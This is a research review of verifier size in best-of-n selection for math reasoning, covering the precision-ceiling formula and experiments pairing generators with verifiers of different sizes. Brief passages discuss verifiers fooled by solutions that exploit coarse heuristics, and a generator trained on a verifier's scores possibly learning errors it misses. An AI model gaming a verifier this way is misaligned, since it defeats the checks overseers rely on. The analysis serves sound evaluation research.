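# How large a verifier must be to rank a generator's answers in best-of-n mathematical reasoning

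## Best-of-n selection, and what it asks of a verifier

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without training it further. The model, called the generator, writes n solutions to a problem. A second model, called the verifier, scores each solution without access to the reference answer, and the system submits the highest-scoring one. The generator picks each piece of text partly at random, so its solutions differ, and it may solve a problem on one attempt after failing on another.

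Best-of-n selection shifts part of the work from writing solutions to judging them, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much compute a competent verifier needs. A verifier with a tenth of the generator's parameters would add little compute, while one as large as the generator would add considerably more. Verifier size also matters for AI safety, because one proposal for supervising powerful models is to have smaller models check their work.

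### Verifiers, and voting without one

Verifiers differ in how they reach a verdict and in what they score. A scalar verifier reads the problem and a solution in one pass and outputs a number. Many reward models, which are trained to predict how good an answer is, work this way. A generative verifier writes out its checking before it gives a verdict. An outcome verifier gives one score to the whole solution, while a process verifier scores each step, so an error in the third line counts against a solution even if the algebra after it is sound. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, traces the use of trained verifiers to 2021 work by Karl Cobbe and colleagues, and describes step-by-step supervision as more effective but more expensive.

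*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) distinguishes ranking, which picks the best of several candidates, from verification in the strict sense, which accepts or rejects each candidate on its own. A numerical score can be used for both, since a threshold converts it into a decision to accept or reject. But the two uses have different limits, as the formulas below show.

Majority voting is the baseline that any verifier has to beat. It submits the final answer that appears most often among the n solutions, so it needs no second model. Voting works well when the correct answer is the most common one, even if it appears in far fewer than half of the solutions. If 30% of solutions reach the correct answer, the vote succeeds when the wrong answers scatter over dozens of values, but fails when 35% of solutions share a single wrong answer. In the second case, drawing more solutions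 makes failure more certain. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this limit the modal ceiling. A verifier has no such limit in principle, because it can pick out a correct solution that the generator rarely produces.

### Coverage and the generation-verification gap

Best-of-n can succeed only if at least one of the n candidates is correct. The probability of this is called coverage, or pass@n. If the generator solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In practice, researchers estimate coverage by drawing a larger pool of m solutions, counting the c correct ones, and computing the chance that a random subset of n contains at least one correct solution. This chance is 1 − C(m − c, n)/C(m, n), where C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from m.

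Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, compared coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, with the accuracy of the answers selected. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to draw 10,000 solutions to each of 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of fairly hard mathematics problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. They selected answers by majority vote, by the top score of a reward model that also had 8 billion parameters, and by a vote weighted with that model's scores. Over the same increase in samples, the largest improvement in accuracy for any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

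In this report, the generation-verification gap is coverage minus the accuracy of the selected answers, as in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025). In the MATH experiment, the gap is 57 percentage points at 10,000 samples. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses the term differently, calling the gap positive whenever selection, including majority voting, beats a single sample. Under that definition, a large gap is good rather than bad.

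Brown and colleagues' figures are for models from 2024, and verifiers have improved since. But when Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) rescored the same public pool of solutions with six more recent reward models in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, they found that best-of-n accuracy often still falls further behind coverage as n grows.

On easy problems, at least, the gap is not just an artefact of lucky guesses, because most solutions with correct answers also contain valid reasoning that a verifier could use to identify them. Brown and colleagues read 105 such solutions to problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and judged the reasoning valid in 96 of them. Even on problems where the generator succeeded at most a tenth of the time, they judged 11 of 15 solutions valid, and three of the other four belonged to a problem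 whose official answer was wrong.

### A verifier is not an answer key

Coverage figures come from a program that marks a solution correct if its final answer matches the reference answer. Brown and colleagues call this program an oracle verifier. It can be a few lines of code, so its size doesn't indicate how hard it is to judge a solution without a reference answer. The literature often uses "verifier" both for this kind of program and for a system that judges solutions without the reference answer, particularly in work on training, where the program supplies the reward. In what follows, a verifier never sees the reference answer.

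A proof assistant such as Lean can certify a formal proof without knowing the solution in advance, so in formal mathematics any gain in coverage is an equal gain in accuracy. *When More Sampling Hurts* treats domains with such a sound checker as the exception. Elsewhere the available verifiers score a proxy for correctness, and a wrong answer can pass. Even with an answer key, checkers for mathematics benchmarks often recognise only some of the valid responses, as *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out.

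### What "size" can mean

The question of how large a verifier must be is really three questions, because the word covers quantities that can move independently.

Parameter count is the most literal measure of a verifier's size. The size ratio, verifier parameters divided by generator parameters, was about 1 when Brown and colleagues scored solutions from the 8-billion-parameter generator, and about 0.11 when they applied the same reward model to solutions from a 70-billion-parameter generator. Parameter count is easy to look up but is a poor guide to quality across different training recipes. In the experiments of Yano and colleagues, which cover programming as well as mathematics, a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series selected correct answers 37.3% of the time at 8,192 samples, compared with 34.3% for an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI.

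A verifier's problem-solving ability is how often it would get the right answer if it solved the problems itself. A small, recently trained model may solve more problems than a much larger, older one. A finding that verifiers need to be "strong" may therefore be about ability, without establishing how many parameters they need.

Compute per verdict is the amount of calculation a verifier does for each judgement. A scalar verifier processes the solution once and outputs a score. A generative verifier also processes everything it writes, so it can use more compute than a larger scalar verifier. For example, a 1-billion-parameter generative verifier that writes 2,000 tokens of checking (a token is a word or part of one) can use more than an 8-billion-parameter scalar verifier that reads a 200-token solution.

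### The precision ceiling

A verifier affects best-of-n accuracy through two rates: the true positive rate, t, which is the share of correct solutions it accepts, and the false positive rate, f, which is the share of wrong solutions it accepts. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives from these rates an exact formula for accuracy when the system submits a randomly chosen accepted solution. If the verifier rejects every solution, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

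Take a problem with solve rate p. Each sample is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp. It is wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The total probability of acceptance is therefore s = a + f(1 − p). If the samples are independent, the verifier rejects all n of them with probability (1 − s)^n. Whenever it accepts at least one, a random choice among the accepted solutions is correct with probability a/s. Multiplying the two parts gives the success rate:

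S_n = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

As n grows the second factor approaches 1, and accuracy approaches a/s. This is the precision ceiling. More sampling cannot lift it.

The ceiling becomes easier to interpret as odds. Among accepted solutions, the ratio of correct to wrong is a divided by f(1 − p), that is, tp/(f(1 − p)). Rearranged:

odds of being correct after acceptance = p/(1 − p) × t/f

The first term is the odds that a random solution is correct, which depends only on the generator and the problem. The verifier only multiplies these odds by t/f, as in Bayes' rule. Parameter count is not in the expression, so a small verifier with the same t and f as a large one has the same ceiling.

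Suppose that p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2. Then a = 0.27 and s = 0.41, and the ceiling is about 66%. Coverage at 16 samples is already above 99%, so nearly all the remaining failures come from selection. The odds that a sampled solution is correct are 3 to 7, and the verifier's acceptance multiplies them by 4.5, to about 1.9 to 1. Halving the false positive rate to 0.1 doubles the multiplier and raises the ceiling to about 79%, while raising the true positive rate from 0.9 to 1 raises it only to 68%. Accepting bad solutions does harm at any n, but rejecting some good ones does little if the generator can supply more.

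With very few samples, using a verifier can lower the success rate. At n = 1 the formula reduces to tp, or 27% in the example, which is worse than submitting the only solution unchecked. Iyengar observed this effect on software-repair tasks, where filtering a single attempt through a verifier cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

The multiplier a system needs depends heavily on the difficulty of the problem. To reach a ceiling of 90% with t = 0.9, a verifier may accept 10% of wrong solutions if the generator solves the problem half the time, but only about 1% if it solves the problem one time in ten, and about 0.1% if it solves it one time in a hundred. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and this share grows as the solve rate falls. A solution accepted after repeated failures is more likely to be wrong than one accepted early.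 Human re-marking of accepted solutions in that study confirmed the trend.

Real verifiers can accept many wrong solutions. Iyengar computed pooled acceptance rates for eight language models judging a 70-billion-parameter generator's solutions to MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. A judge drawn at random accepted 93.1% of correct solutions and 50.7% of wrong ones. Acceptance by such a judge therefore multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by about 1.8.

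The formula also accounts for the early plateau. Each additional sample multiplies the remaining gap to the ceiling by 1 − s, and s is at least the smaller of t and f. In the worked example, eight samples bring accuracy within about 1.5% of its ceiling. Coverage rises much more slowly, over thousands of samples, when the problem set includes very hard problems. Brown and colleagues found that their selection methods flattened at around 100 samples while coverage kept rising. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* uses a different mathematical approach and also finds that the generator's coverage and the verifier's error rates together determine how far selection falls short.

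### Picking the top score

Best-of-n usually takes the solution with the highest score rather than a random one from those the verifier accepts, and this changes what the verifier has to get right. Iyengar shows that accuracy then tends towards the precision at the top of the score range, which is the share of correct solutions among those with the highest scores the verifier ever gives.

If 5% of all solutions fall in a verifier's top band and 80% of those are correct, best-of-n accuracy approaches 80% as n grows. If only 40% are correct, accuracy approaches 40%, however well the scores separate good solutions from bad ones lower down. Average precision can therefore mislead in either direction. In Iyengar's data, choosing the solution with the top combined score from many verifiers gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with roughly 81% for choosing at random among solutions that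 a judge accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top combined score gave about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge's verdict.

Yano and colleagues treat top-score selection as a race. Among n solutions, the best-scoring correct one competes with the best-scoring wrong one, and best-of-n succeeds when the correct one is ahead. At n = 2 the race depends on an ordinary comparison: a second sample helps if a random correct solution outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. At large n only the upper tails of the two score distributions matter. If the scores follow bell curves, the highest of n draws grows roughly as μ + σ√(2 ln n), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. The side with the greater spread must win eventually, even from a lower mean. When correct solutions have the higher mean and wrong ones the greater spread, accuracy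 first rises with n and then falls, with the crossover near

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where the subscripts c and w stand for correct and wrong.

In measured scores, correct solutions often have the higher mean and wrong ones the greater variance. For GSM8K solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen3 gave correct solutions a mean score of 6.4 with a variance of 2.2, and wrong ones a mean of 2.5 with a variance of 7.5. With these values, the crossover comes at about 125 samples. Across problems, Yano and colleagues found this pattern in about 71% of cases.

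Oversampling appears to reduce accuracy on only a minority of problems, and gains on the others outweigh the harm. The scores in the GSM8K example have a longer tail on the low side, so much of the extra variance among wrong solutions comes from very low scores, which best-of-n never selects. With the same Skywork model, accuracy over the whole pool rose from 33.5% at 32 samples to 39.5% at 8,192, although it fell from 15.7% to 4.9% on the cases that the researchers had classed as showing the decline.

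### A test with a deliberately corrupted verifier

An experiment by Hou provides a simple check on the precision ceiling because it fixes the error rates exactly. OLMo-2-0425-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, wrote 32 solutions to each of 512 GSM8K questions. Hou then selected among them using a checker that holds the reference answer, with a set fraction of its verdicts reversed. The experiment shows how a given error rate affects selection, but not how large a real verifier must be, since the checker is an answer key with added noise. If a fraction ε of verdicts is flipped, then t = 1 − ε and f = ε. Because there are only two possible scores, picking the top score means picking among the accepted solutions.

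The table compares the measured best-of-32 accuracy with two predictions from the formula. The first assumes that every question has the generator's average solve rate of 0.209. The second assumes that solve rates vary across questions according to a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, chosen to match both that average and the measured coverage of 0.772 at 32 samples.

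| Verdicts flipped | Predicted, equal difficulty | Predicted, unequal difficulty | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.999 | 0.772 (matched by design) | 0.772 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.531 |
| 30% | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.287 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.211 |

Assuming equal difficulty gives the formula the right shape but makes it too optimistic, by 17 points at a 10% flip rate. Allowing for unequal difficulty removes most of the error. At a 30% flip rate, the remaining error is about three points, compared with a standard error of roughly two points for a sample of 512 questions.

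This happens because, for any verifier better than chance, the ceiling rises steeply as p leaves zero and then levels off. A verifier can't help on a problem the generator never solves, and it can add little on one the generator nearly always solves. With the earlier verifier (t = 0.9, f = 0.2), two problems with solve rates of 0 and 0.6 have ceilings of 0% and 87%, which average 44%. Applying the formula to their average solve rate of 0.3 gives 66%. At a 50% flip rate, the verifier is a coin toss and leaves the odds unchanged, so the curve becomes a straight line and the spread of difficulty makes no difference. The last row of the table therefore agrees without any correction.

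Difficulty is just as uneven on MATH. Iyengar notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's solve rate averages 27% across the 128-problem set. Ten samples would give 96% coverage if every problem were equally hard, but the measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. Forecasting best-of-n accuracy from a benchmark average therefore tends to overstate what any verifier can achieve.

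In Hou's experiment, majority voting over the same 32 solutions scored 0.455. The checker with 10% of its verdicts flipped scored well above that, but the one with 30% flipped scored well below it, even though it was still right 70% of the time. A verifier can therefore be much more accurate than chance and still do worse than majority voting, which needs no verifier. Hou also tested a selector that looked only at whether a solution followed the required format. It scored 0.213, no better than picking at random.

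Hou attributes the large harm from small error rates to taking a maximum, because the leading candidates have nearly equal scores and a small disturbance can change the winner. A simpler explanation is enough when the verifier only accepts or rejects each solution. Wrong solutions outnumber correct ones by almost four to one in this pool, so even with a 10% false positive rate, about 30% of accepted solutions are wrong before accounting for uneven difficulty.

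The flips in this experiment are random across solutions, whereas a real verifier's mistakes tend to cluster on certain plausible wrong answers, and other verifiers often make the same mistakes. A verifier's error rates can also vary with the problem and the generator, so t and f measured for one verifier and generator may not hold for another pair.

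## Experiments that vary verifier size and generator size separately

The odds formula behind the precision ceiling has one term for the generator and one for the verifier, and a larger model could improve either. To learn which improvement helps more, researchers have to enlarge one model while holding the other fixed. Most published experiments pair a generator with a verifier of the same size, which mixes the two effects. Two experiments on GSM8K separated the effects and reached opposite conclusions.

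### GPT-3 models in 2021

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, created the GSM8K dataset and trained verifiers for it from OpenAI's GPT-3 models, mainly at 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. These models are obsolete, but later work, including the experiment that contradicts this one, uses much the same method.

The generator was fine-tuned for only two passes through the roughly 7,500 training problems, because further training made its solutions more alike, which lowers coverage. It then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled every solution by its final answer alone, so flawed reasoning that reached the right number counted as correct. The verifier was a language model with a small extra output that estimates, after each token, the probability that the solution is correct. It was trained for a single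 pass on the roughly 750,000 labelled solutions. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system submitted the one the verifier scored highest.

With both models at 6 billion parameters, this system slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer per problem. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that verification helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. The verifier didn't help when there were few training problems, and the 175-billion-parameter pair needed fewer of them than the 6-billion-parameter pair before verification improved its results.

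Cobbe and colleagues then varied the two sizes separately. A large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. They plotted this comparison but gave no accuracies in the text, so it shows which combination was better but not how many added verifier parameters would match a given increase in generator parameters. Verification remained effective even when the verifier was much smaller than the generator, and they suspected that their verifiers often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

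They did not test that suspicion directly, but another of their results fits it. The 6-billion-parameter system's accuracy rose as the verifier was given more solutions to choose from, up to 400, and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to solutions that fool the verifier, and a verifier that relies on surface cues should be easy to fool once the pool is large enough.

But the size comparison would look the same if the verifiers were checking carefully. By the odds formula, a better generator raises accuracy even if the verifier's error rates stay the same. In this experiment, the 6-billion-parameter generator solved about 21% of test problems with a single solution, and the 175-billion-parameter generator solved far more.

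### The opposite result in TinyGSM

In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) worked with much smaller models. They had GPT-3.5 write 12.3 million grade-school problems with solutions written as short Python programs, and used them to fine-tune three generators with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. To train the verifiers, they had the generators write 48 solutions to each of the original GSM8K training questions, then trained copies of the fine-tuned models to predict whether a solution's final answer was right. At test time, the verifier chose among 48 candidates.

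The grid below gives the percentage of GSM8K test questions answered correctly. The top row is for a single solution with no verifier.

| | 125M generator | 350M generator | 1.3B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 63.1 | 65.9 | 68.2 |
| 125M verifier | 68.9 | 68.8 | 71.7 |
| 350M verifier | 67.3 | 71.3 | 78.3 |
| 1.3B verifier | 76.1 | 79.2 | 81.5 |

Two models of 1.3 billion parameters passed 80%. Cobbe and colleagues had estimated, using what they called a naive extrapolation, that fine-tuning alone would need a model with 10^16 parameters to reach that level.

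Liu and colleagues concluded that verifier size mattered more than generator size. Enlarging the verifier from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters added 7.2 points, while the same enlargement of the generator added 5.1. These figures are not quite comparable, because the verifier's gain was measured with the smallest generator and the generator's gain with no verifier. The grid allows a fairer comparison. Enlarging the generator adds 2.8, 11.0 or 5.4 points, depending on the verifier, averaging 6.4. Enlarging the verifier adds 7.2, 10.4 or 9.8 points, depending on the generator, averaging 9.1. The average gain is still larger for the verifier, but by less than three points, and the largest single gain, 11.0 points, comes from enlarging the generator with the 350-million-parameter verifier.

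Swapping the generator and verifier sizes gives the closest match to the 2021 comparison. A 125-million-parameter generator with a 1.3-billion-parameter verifier scored 76.1%, which is 4.4 points higher than the 71.7% for the reverse. The differences in the other swaps are too small to show which arrangement is better. Using the larger model as the verifier scored 0.9 points higher with the 350-million and 1.3-billion sizes, but 1.5 points lower with the 125-million and 350-million sizes. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 questions, so each score has a standard error of a little over one point.

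The advantage also shrinks on SVAMP, a set of 1,000 arithmetic word problems with deliberately confusing wording, on which Liu and colleagues ran the same models without further training. The small generator with the large verifier scored 74.1%, and the reverse pairing scored 72.2%. The best result, 79.0%, came from the 350-million-parameter generator with the 1.3-billion-parameter verifier. Switching to the largest generator lowered the score to 75.6%.

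### Can the two results be reconciled?

One explanation is that heavy training on synthetic problems had made TinyGSM's generators nearly equal in ability, so enlarging them could help only a little. Their scores without a verifier support this, since going from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters raised the odds of a correct solution from 1.7 to 2.1, a factor of 1.25. Liu and colleagues list scores of 14.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 56.8% for the 70-billion-parameter version, so a similar tenfold increase in size multiplied the odds by nearly eight. After fine-tuning on MetaMath, another set of synthetic problems, the same two Llama models scored 66.5% and 82.3%, and the factor fell to 2.3. This kind of training does appear to narrow the differences between generators of different sizes.

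The generators' near-equal accuracy on a single solution does not fully explain the results, because the larger generator added 11 points under the 350-million-parameter verifier. Generators with similar single-solution accuracy can also differ in how often at least one of many solutions is correct. In early versions of these models, at least one of 32 solutions was correct for 94% of questions with the 1.3-billion-parameter generator and 82.5% with the 350-million-parameter one. A good enough verifier could have used the larger generator's extra correct solutions, but even the best verifier in the grid fell well short of 94%.

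The verifiers also began close together in problem-solving ability, because they started as copies of the same fine-tuned models. The 1.3-billion-parameter model solved only five points more than the 125-million-parameter one, yet as a verifier it raised accuracy by seven to ten points more. In this experiment, having more parameters seems to have helped a model learn to judge solutions in a way that its problem-solving ability did not predict. The verifier may not have learned to check solutions carefully, however. When Liu and colleagues coloured each token by the verifier's running score, the colours sometimes matched a human reading of the program and sometimes made no sense, even where the final verdict was right. They thought the verifier might be using patterns specific to one generator's output, which is close to the suspicion raised in 2021.

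The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. Cobbe and colleagues showed that the generator's size mattered more than the verifier's, which leaves open how much the verifier's size mattered. If enlarging a GPT-3 verifier had added nine points and enlarging the generator fifteen, the 2021 result would still hold and would be consistent with TinyGSM's finding about verifiers. Which model's size appears to matter more depends on how much ability the extra parameters add in a given model family.

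### Small verifiers on much larger generators

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared mixed-size pairs with majority voting, which neither of the previous experiments did. They trained process verifiers without human labels by having a model write eight continuations from each step of a solution and labelling the step good if at least one continuation reached the correct answer. To rank 256 candidates, they scored each solution by its lowest step score.

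These verifiers beat majority voting when they were the same size as the generator, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. A larger verifier significantly improved the results of a 7-billion-parameter generator, but a smaller verifier paired with a 70-billion-parameter generator did worse than majority voting. As the number of candidates grew, accuracy kept rising with the 70-billion-parameter verifier but tended to fall with the 7-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues concluded that a verifier should be more capable than its generator.

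Their main results show that "more capable" need not mean larger. On MATH-500, they used a single verifier built on Llemma-34B, a model specialised in mathematics, to rank solutions from three generators:

- For Llama 2 70B, about twice the verifier's size, accuracy rose from 39.4% with majority voting to 44.5% with the verifier.
- For DeepSeek 67B, also about twice its size, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 47.0%.
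- For Llemma-34B itself, accuracy rose from 44.2% to 46.0%.

The gain was largest for the generator with the most parameters, which was also the weakest of the three. Under majority voting, it scored five points below Llemma-34B despite having twice the parameters. The verifier was half the size of this generator but better at solving problems. The gains for the two stronger generators were under two points, which is not much on a set of 500 problems.

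A further experiment changed a generator's ability without changing its size. Wang and colleagues built a verifier on Mistral-7B and used it to rank solutions from a Mistral-7B generator. Selection by the verifier scored 37.3% on MATH-500, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. They then trained the generator by reinforcement learning, with the verifier's step scores as the reward. With the improved generator, majority voting scored 42.3% and selection by the verifier scored 41.1%. The verifier went from 2.2 points ahead of majority voting to 1.2 points behind, although the size ratio remained 1.

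Wang and colleagues explain this by saying that the original verifier was no longer good enough for the stronger generator. Alternatively, a generator trained to raise a verifier's scores may learn to make the kinds of error that the verifier misses. An outcome verifier that played no part in training this generator also went from 1.3 points above majority voting to 1.0 below, so a verifier can become too weak even for a generator that was not trained on its scores. This only partly separates the two explanations, because both verifiers had learned from solutions by earlier, weaker models.

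### Judges from 7 to 70 billion parameters

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest set of verifier and generator pairings. It introduces JETTS, a benchmark built at Salesforce, and tests ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A judge is a language model fine-tuned to compare or grade responses, often with a written explanation. In the mathematics tests, the judges ranked solutions from six generators with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

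Each generator wrote ten solutions per problem. One of them was the greedy solution, which the model produces by always taking its most probable next token. The judge compared the solutions in pairs, 45 comparisons in all, and the system submitted the one with the most wins. Zhou and colleagues scored the outcome by normalised helpfulness:

h = (accuracy with the judge − accuracy of greedy solutions) / (coverage − accuracy of greedy solutions)

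If greedy solutions are right 60% of the time, coverage is 90%, and the judge's choices are right 66% of the time, then h is 0.2, so the judge captured a fifth of the available improvement. A negative h means that submitting the greedy solution would have been better than using the judge.

On mathematics, the judge's helpfulness rose with the ratio of its size to the generator's, and the trend was statistically significant. At a ratio of about 0.1, for example when an 8-billion-parameter judge ranks solutions from a 70-billion-parameter generator, helpfulness was negative on average. Small judges did help large generators follow instructions, so the failure is specific to harder material. On programming, helpfulness was negative at every ratio, and the ratio made no difference.

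The pairs with low ratios also have the strongest generators, so a trend in the ratio could be due to either model. Comparing judges from the same series separates the effects better, because each judge was tested with the same generators. Averaged over mathematics, programming and instruction following, Skywork's judges scored 0.039 at 8 billion parameters and 0.177 at 70 billion, while Salesforce's scored 0.035 and 0.171 at the same sizes. Judge size therefore matters in its own right over that range, although scores do not rise steadily with size. Salesforce's 12-billion-parameter judge scored only 0.013, below its 8-billion-parameter judge.

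Zhou and colleagues also compared the judges with majority voting on GSM8K and on the hardest problems in MATH, and no judge reliably did better. On GSM8K, only two of the 70-billion-parameter judges improved substantially on majority voting, and only for fairly weak generators. On the MATH problems, one 70-billion-parameter judge did so, for small and medium generators. A judge had to be much larger than the generator to be worth using instead of majority voting.

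These size effects are easy to miss with the usual tests of reward models. On RewardBench, a popular benchmark in which a model picks the better of two responses, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter judge trailed the 70-billion-parameter one by only 4%. RewardBench takes the two responses from different generators, so a judge can often choose correctly by style or formatting. In best-of-n selection, every candidate comes from the same generator, so those cues mostly disappear. A small verifier that relies on coarse heuristics could therefore score nearly as well as a large one on RewardBench but fail at best-of-n selection.

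The JETTS results may also understate what small verifiers can do, because the judges' training seems to have favoured instruction following. In a related test, Zhou and colleagues used verifiers to pick the best partial solutions after each line, which the generator then continued. On mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model from Alibaba's Qwen series was by far the best verifier, beating judges ten times its size across generators that included models of 70 and 72 billion parameters. Unlike the judges, it had been built to score mathematical steps.

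### Process reward models at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared two process reward models from the Skywork series, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, as verifiers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The verifier-to-generator size ratios were 0.21 and 1. As in the JETTS steering test, the verifier scored partial solutions and the system extended only the best ones. If the verifier checked only at the end, the method would be equivalent to best-of-n.

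The 7-billion-parameter verifier reached the higher peak accuracy with plenty of compute but did poorly with little. However, the small verifier scored every step, while the large one scored every second step. Chen and colleagues found elsewhere in the same paper that the small verifier also did better with less frequent checks when compute was plentiful. Scoring every third step, it brought the generator to about 88% on MATH-500, slightly above its result from scoring every step, with a quarter of the compute. Some or all of the large verifier's advantage could therefore come from checking less often.

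The experiment shows that a verifier with about a fifth of the generator's parameters can work well with a strong mathematical generator, but not how much a larger verifier would improve the results.

### Verifier size against training data

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026) compares making a verifier larger with training it on the right examples. The models received geometry problems together with a written list of the facts in each diagram. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 solutions to each problem. The verifier read one solution at a time and scored it by the probability it gave to "Yes" as the first word of its verdict on the final answer.

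They then added up the scores of all solutions that shared a final answer and submitted the answer with the highest total. This weighted vote scored only slightly higher than plain best-of-n on a set of 184 hard problems with coverage of 79.3%. The 7-billion-parameter verifiers reached 53.4% with the weighted vote and 52.2% with best-of-16, while majority voting reached 42.9%.

The following scores are for the same 184 problems, all with the weighted vote:

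| Verifier | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 32B | None | 47.3% (47.8% after calibration) |
| 7B | Easy and medium problems only | 46.2% |
| 7B | Easy, medium and hard problems | 53.4% (average of three runs) |
| 32B | Easy, medium and hard problems | 57.6% (average of two runs) |

With the same training data, the larger verifiers scored 4.17 points higher. Training made more difference than size, as a 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on suitable examples beat an untrained 32-billion-parameter model by more than five points. A 32-billion-parameter model writing one solution per problem got 50.5% of them right, more than the untrained verifier achieved by choosing among 16 candidates. The untrained verifier's ability to solve such problems was therefore not enough for it to give good one-word verdicts on solutions.

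Yue and Qu estimate that in-domain data contributes roughly 10 to 11 points at either size. For the 32-billion-parameter verifier, this matches the difference between the trained and untrained versions. They do not state the baseline for the 7-billion-parameter verifier. The nearest match is its 10.5-point lead over majority voting, but that measures the benefit of using a verifier, not of the data. The 7.2-point gain from adding hard problems to its training set is a more direct measure, though the comparison verifier is a single run. By either measure, the data added more points than the additional 25 billion parameters did.

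The size effect is uncertain. Yue and Qu planned three training runs of the larger verifier and completed two. Both beat all three smaller verifiers, but none of the six differences was statistically significant on its own. A 4.17-point lead on 184 problems is about eight problems. The two sizes also use different generations of base model, Qwen2.5 for the smaller and the newer Qwen3 for the larger, so part of the lead may come from the better generation rather than from size.

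The same project also tested a larger generator. On a harder set of 441 problems, a 14-billion-parameter generator had 2.8 points more coverage than the 7-billion-parameter one, but with the same 7-billion-parameter verifiers, the accuracy of the submitted answers rose by only 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The larger generator produced additional correct solutions, but the verifiers mostly failed to select them. In this situation, Cobbe and colleagues' preference for a larger generator would be poor advice.

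Yue and Qu also tried nine pairings of three generators with three verifiers, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters and drawn from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. On a development set of 81 problems, accuracy ranged from 23.5% to 59.3%. Parameter count could not have predicted this variation, because the size ratio was always close to 1. Changing the generator moved accuracy by as much as 35 points, while changing the verifier moved it by at most 10. They found no reliable benefit from matching the verifier's family to the generator's.

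### The pairings side by side

Scores in the table are comparable only within a row, because the benchmarks, candidate numbers and selection methods differ.

| Study | Generator | Verifier | Size ratio | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | Large (main sizes 6B and 175B) | Small | Below 1 | GSM8K | Better than a small generator with a large verifier |
| Liu and colleagues | 1.3B | 125M | 0.10 | GSM8K | 71.7%; 68.2% unverified |
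| Liu and colleagues | 1.3B | 1.3B | 1 | GSM8K | 81.5%; 68.2% unverified |
| Liu and colleagues | 125M | 1.3B | 10 | GSM8K | 76.1%; 63.1% unverified |
| Wang and colleagues | 70B | Smaller than 70B | Below 1 | Mathematics problems | Worse than majority voting |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Llemma-34B | 0.49 | MATH-500 | 44.5%; 39.4% with majority voting |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek 67B | Llemma-34B | 0.51 | MATH-500 | 47.0%; 45.4% with majority voting |
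| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B | 1 | MATH-500 | 37.3%; 35.1% with majority voting |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B after reinforcement learning | Mistral-7B | 1 | MATH-500 | 41.1%; 42.3% with majority voting |
| Zhou and colleagues | 70B | 8B | About 0.1 | GSM8K, MATH, CHAMP | Worse on average than one greedy solution |
| Chen and colleagues | 7B | 1.5B | 0.21 | MATH-500 | About 88%, scoring every third step |
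| Yue and Qu | 7B | 7B | 1 | 184 geometry problems | 53.4%; 42.9% with majority voting |
| Yue and Qu | 7B | 32B | 4.6 | 184 geometry problems | 57.6%; 42.9% with majority voting |
| Yue and Qu | 14B | 7B | 0.5 | 441 harder geometry problems | 38.6%; 38.0% with a 7B generator |

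## How generator strength and problem difficulty change what a verifier catches

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the Mistral-7B verifier stopped being useful once its generator improved, even though both models stayed the same size. This is consistent with the odds formula, because a verifier's true and false positive rates can change with the generator and the problem. If they change enough, no fixed size ratio can guarantee a good verifier.

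Hope for small verifiers rests on a common argument: checking a solution is easier than finding one, so a less able model can judge a more able one. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, for example, but anyone can multiply the proposed factors together and compare. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, use this example to question the habit of hiring the strongest available model as the verifier. (Yefan Zhou led this study. Yilun Zhou, who led the JETTS study, is a co-author.)

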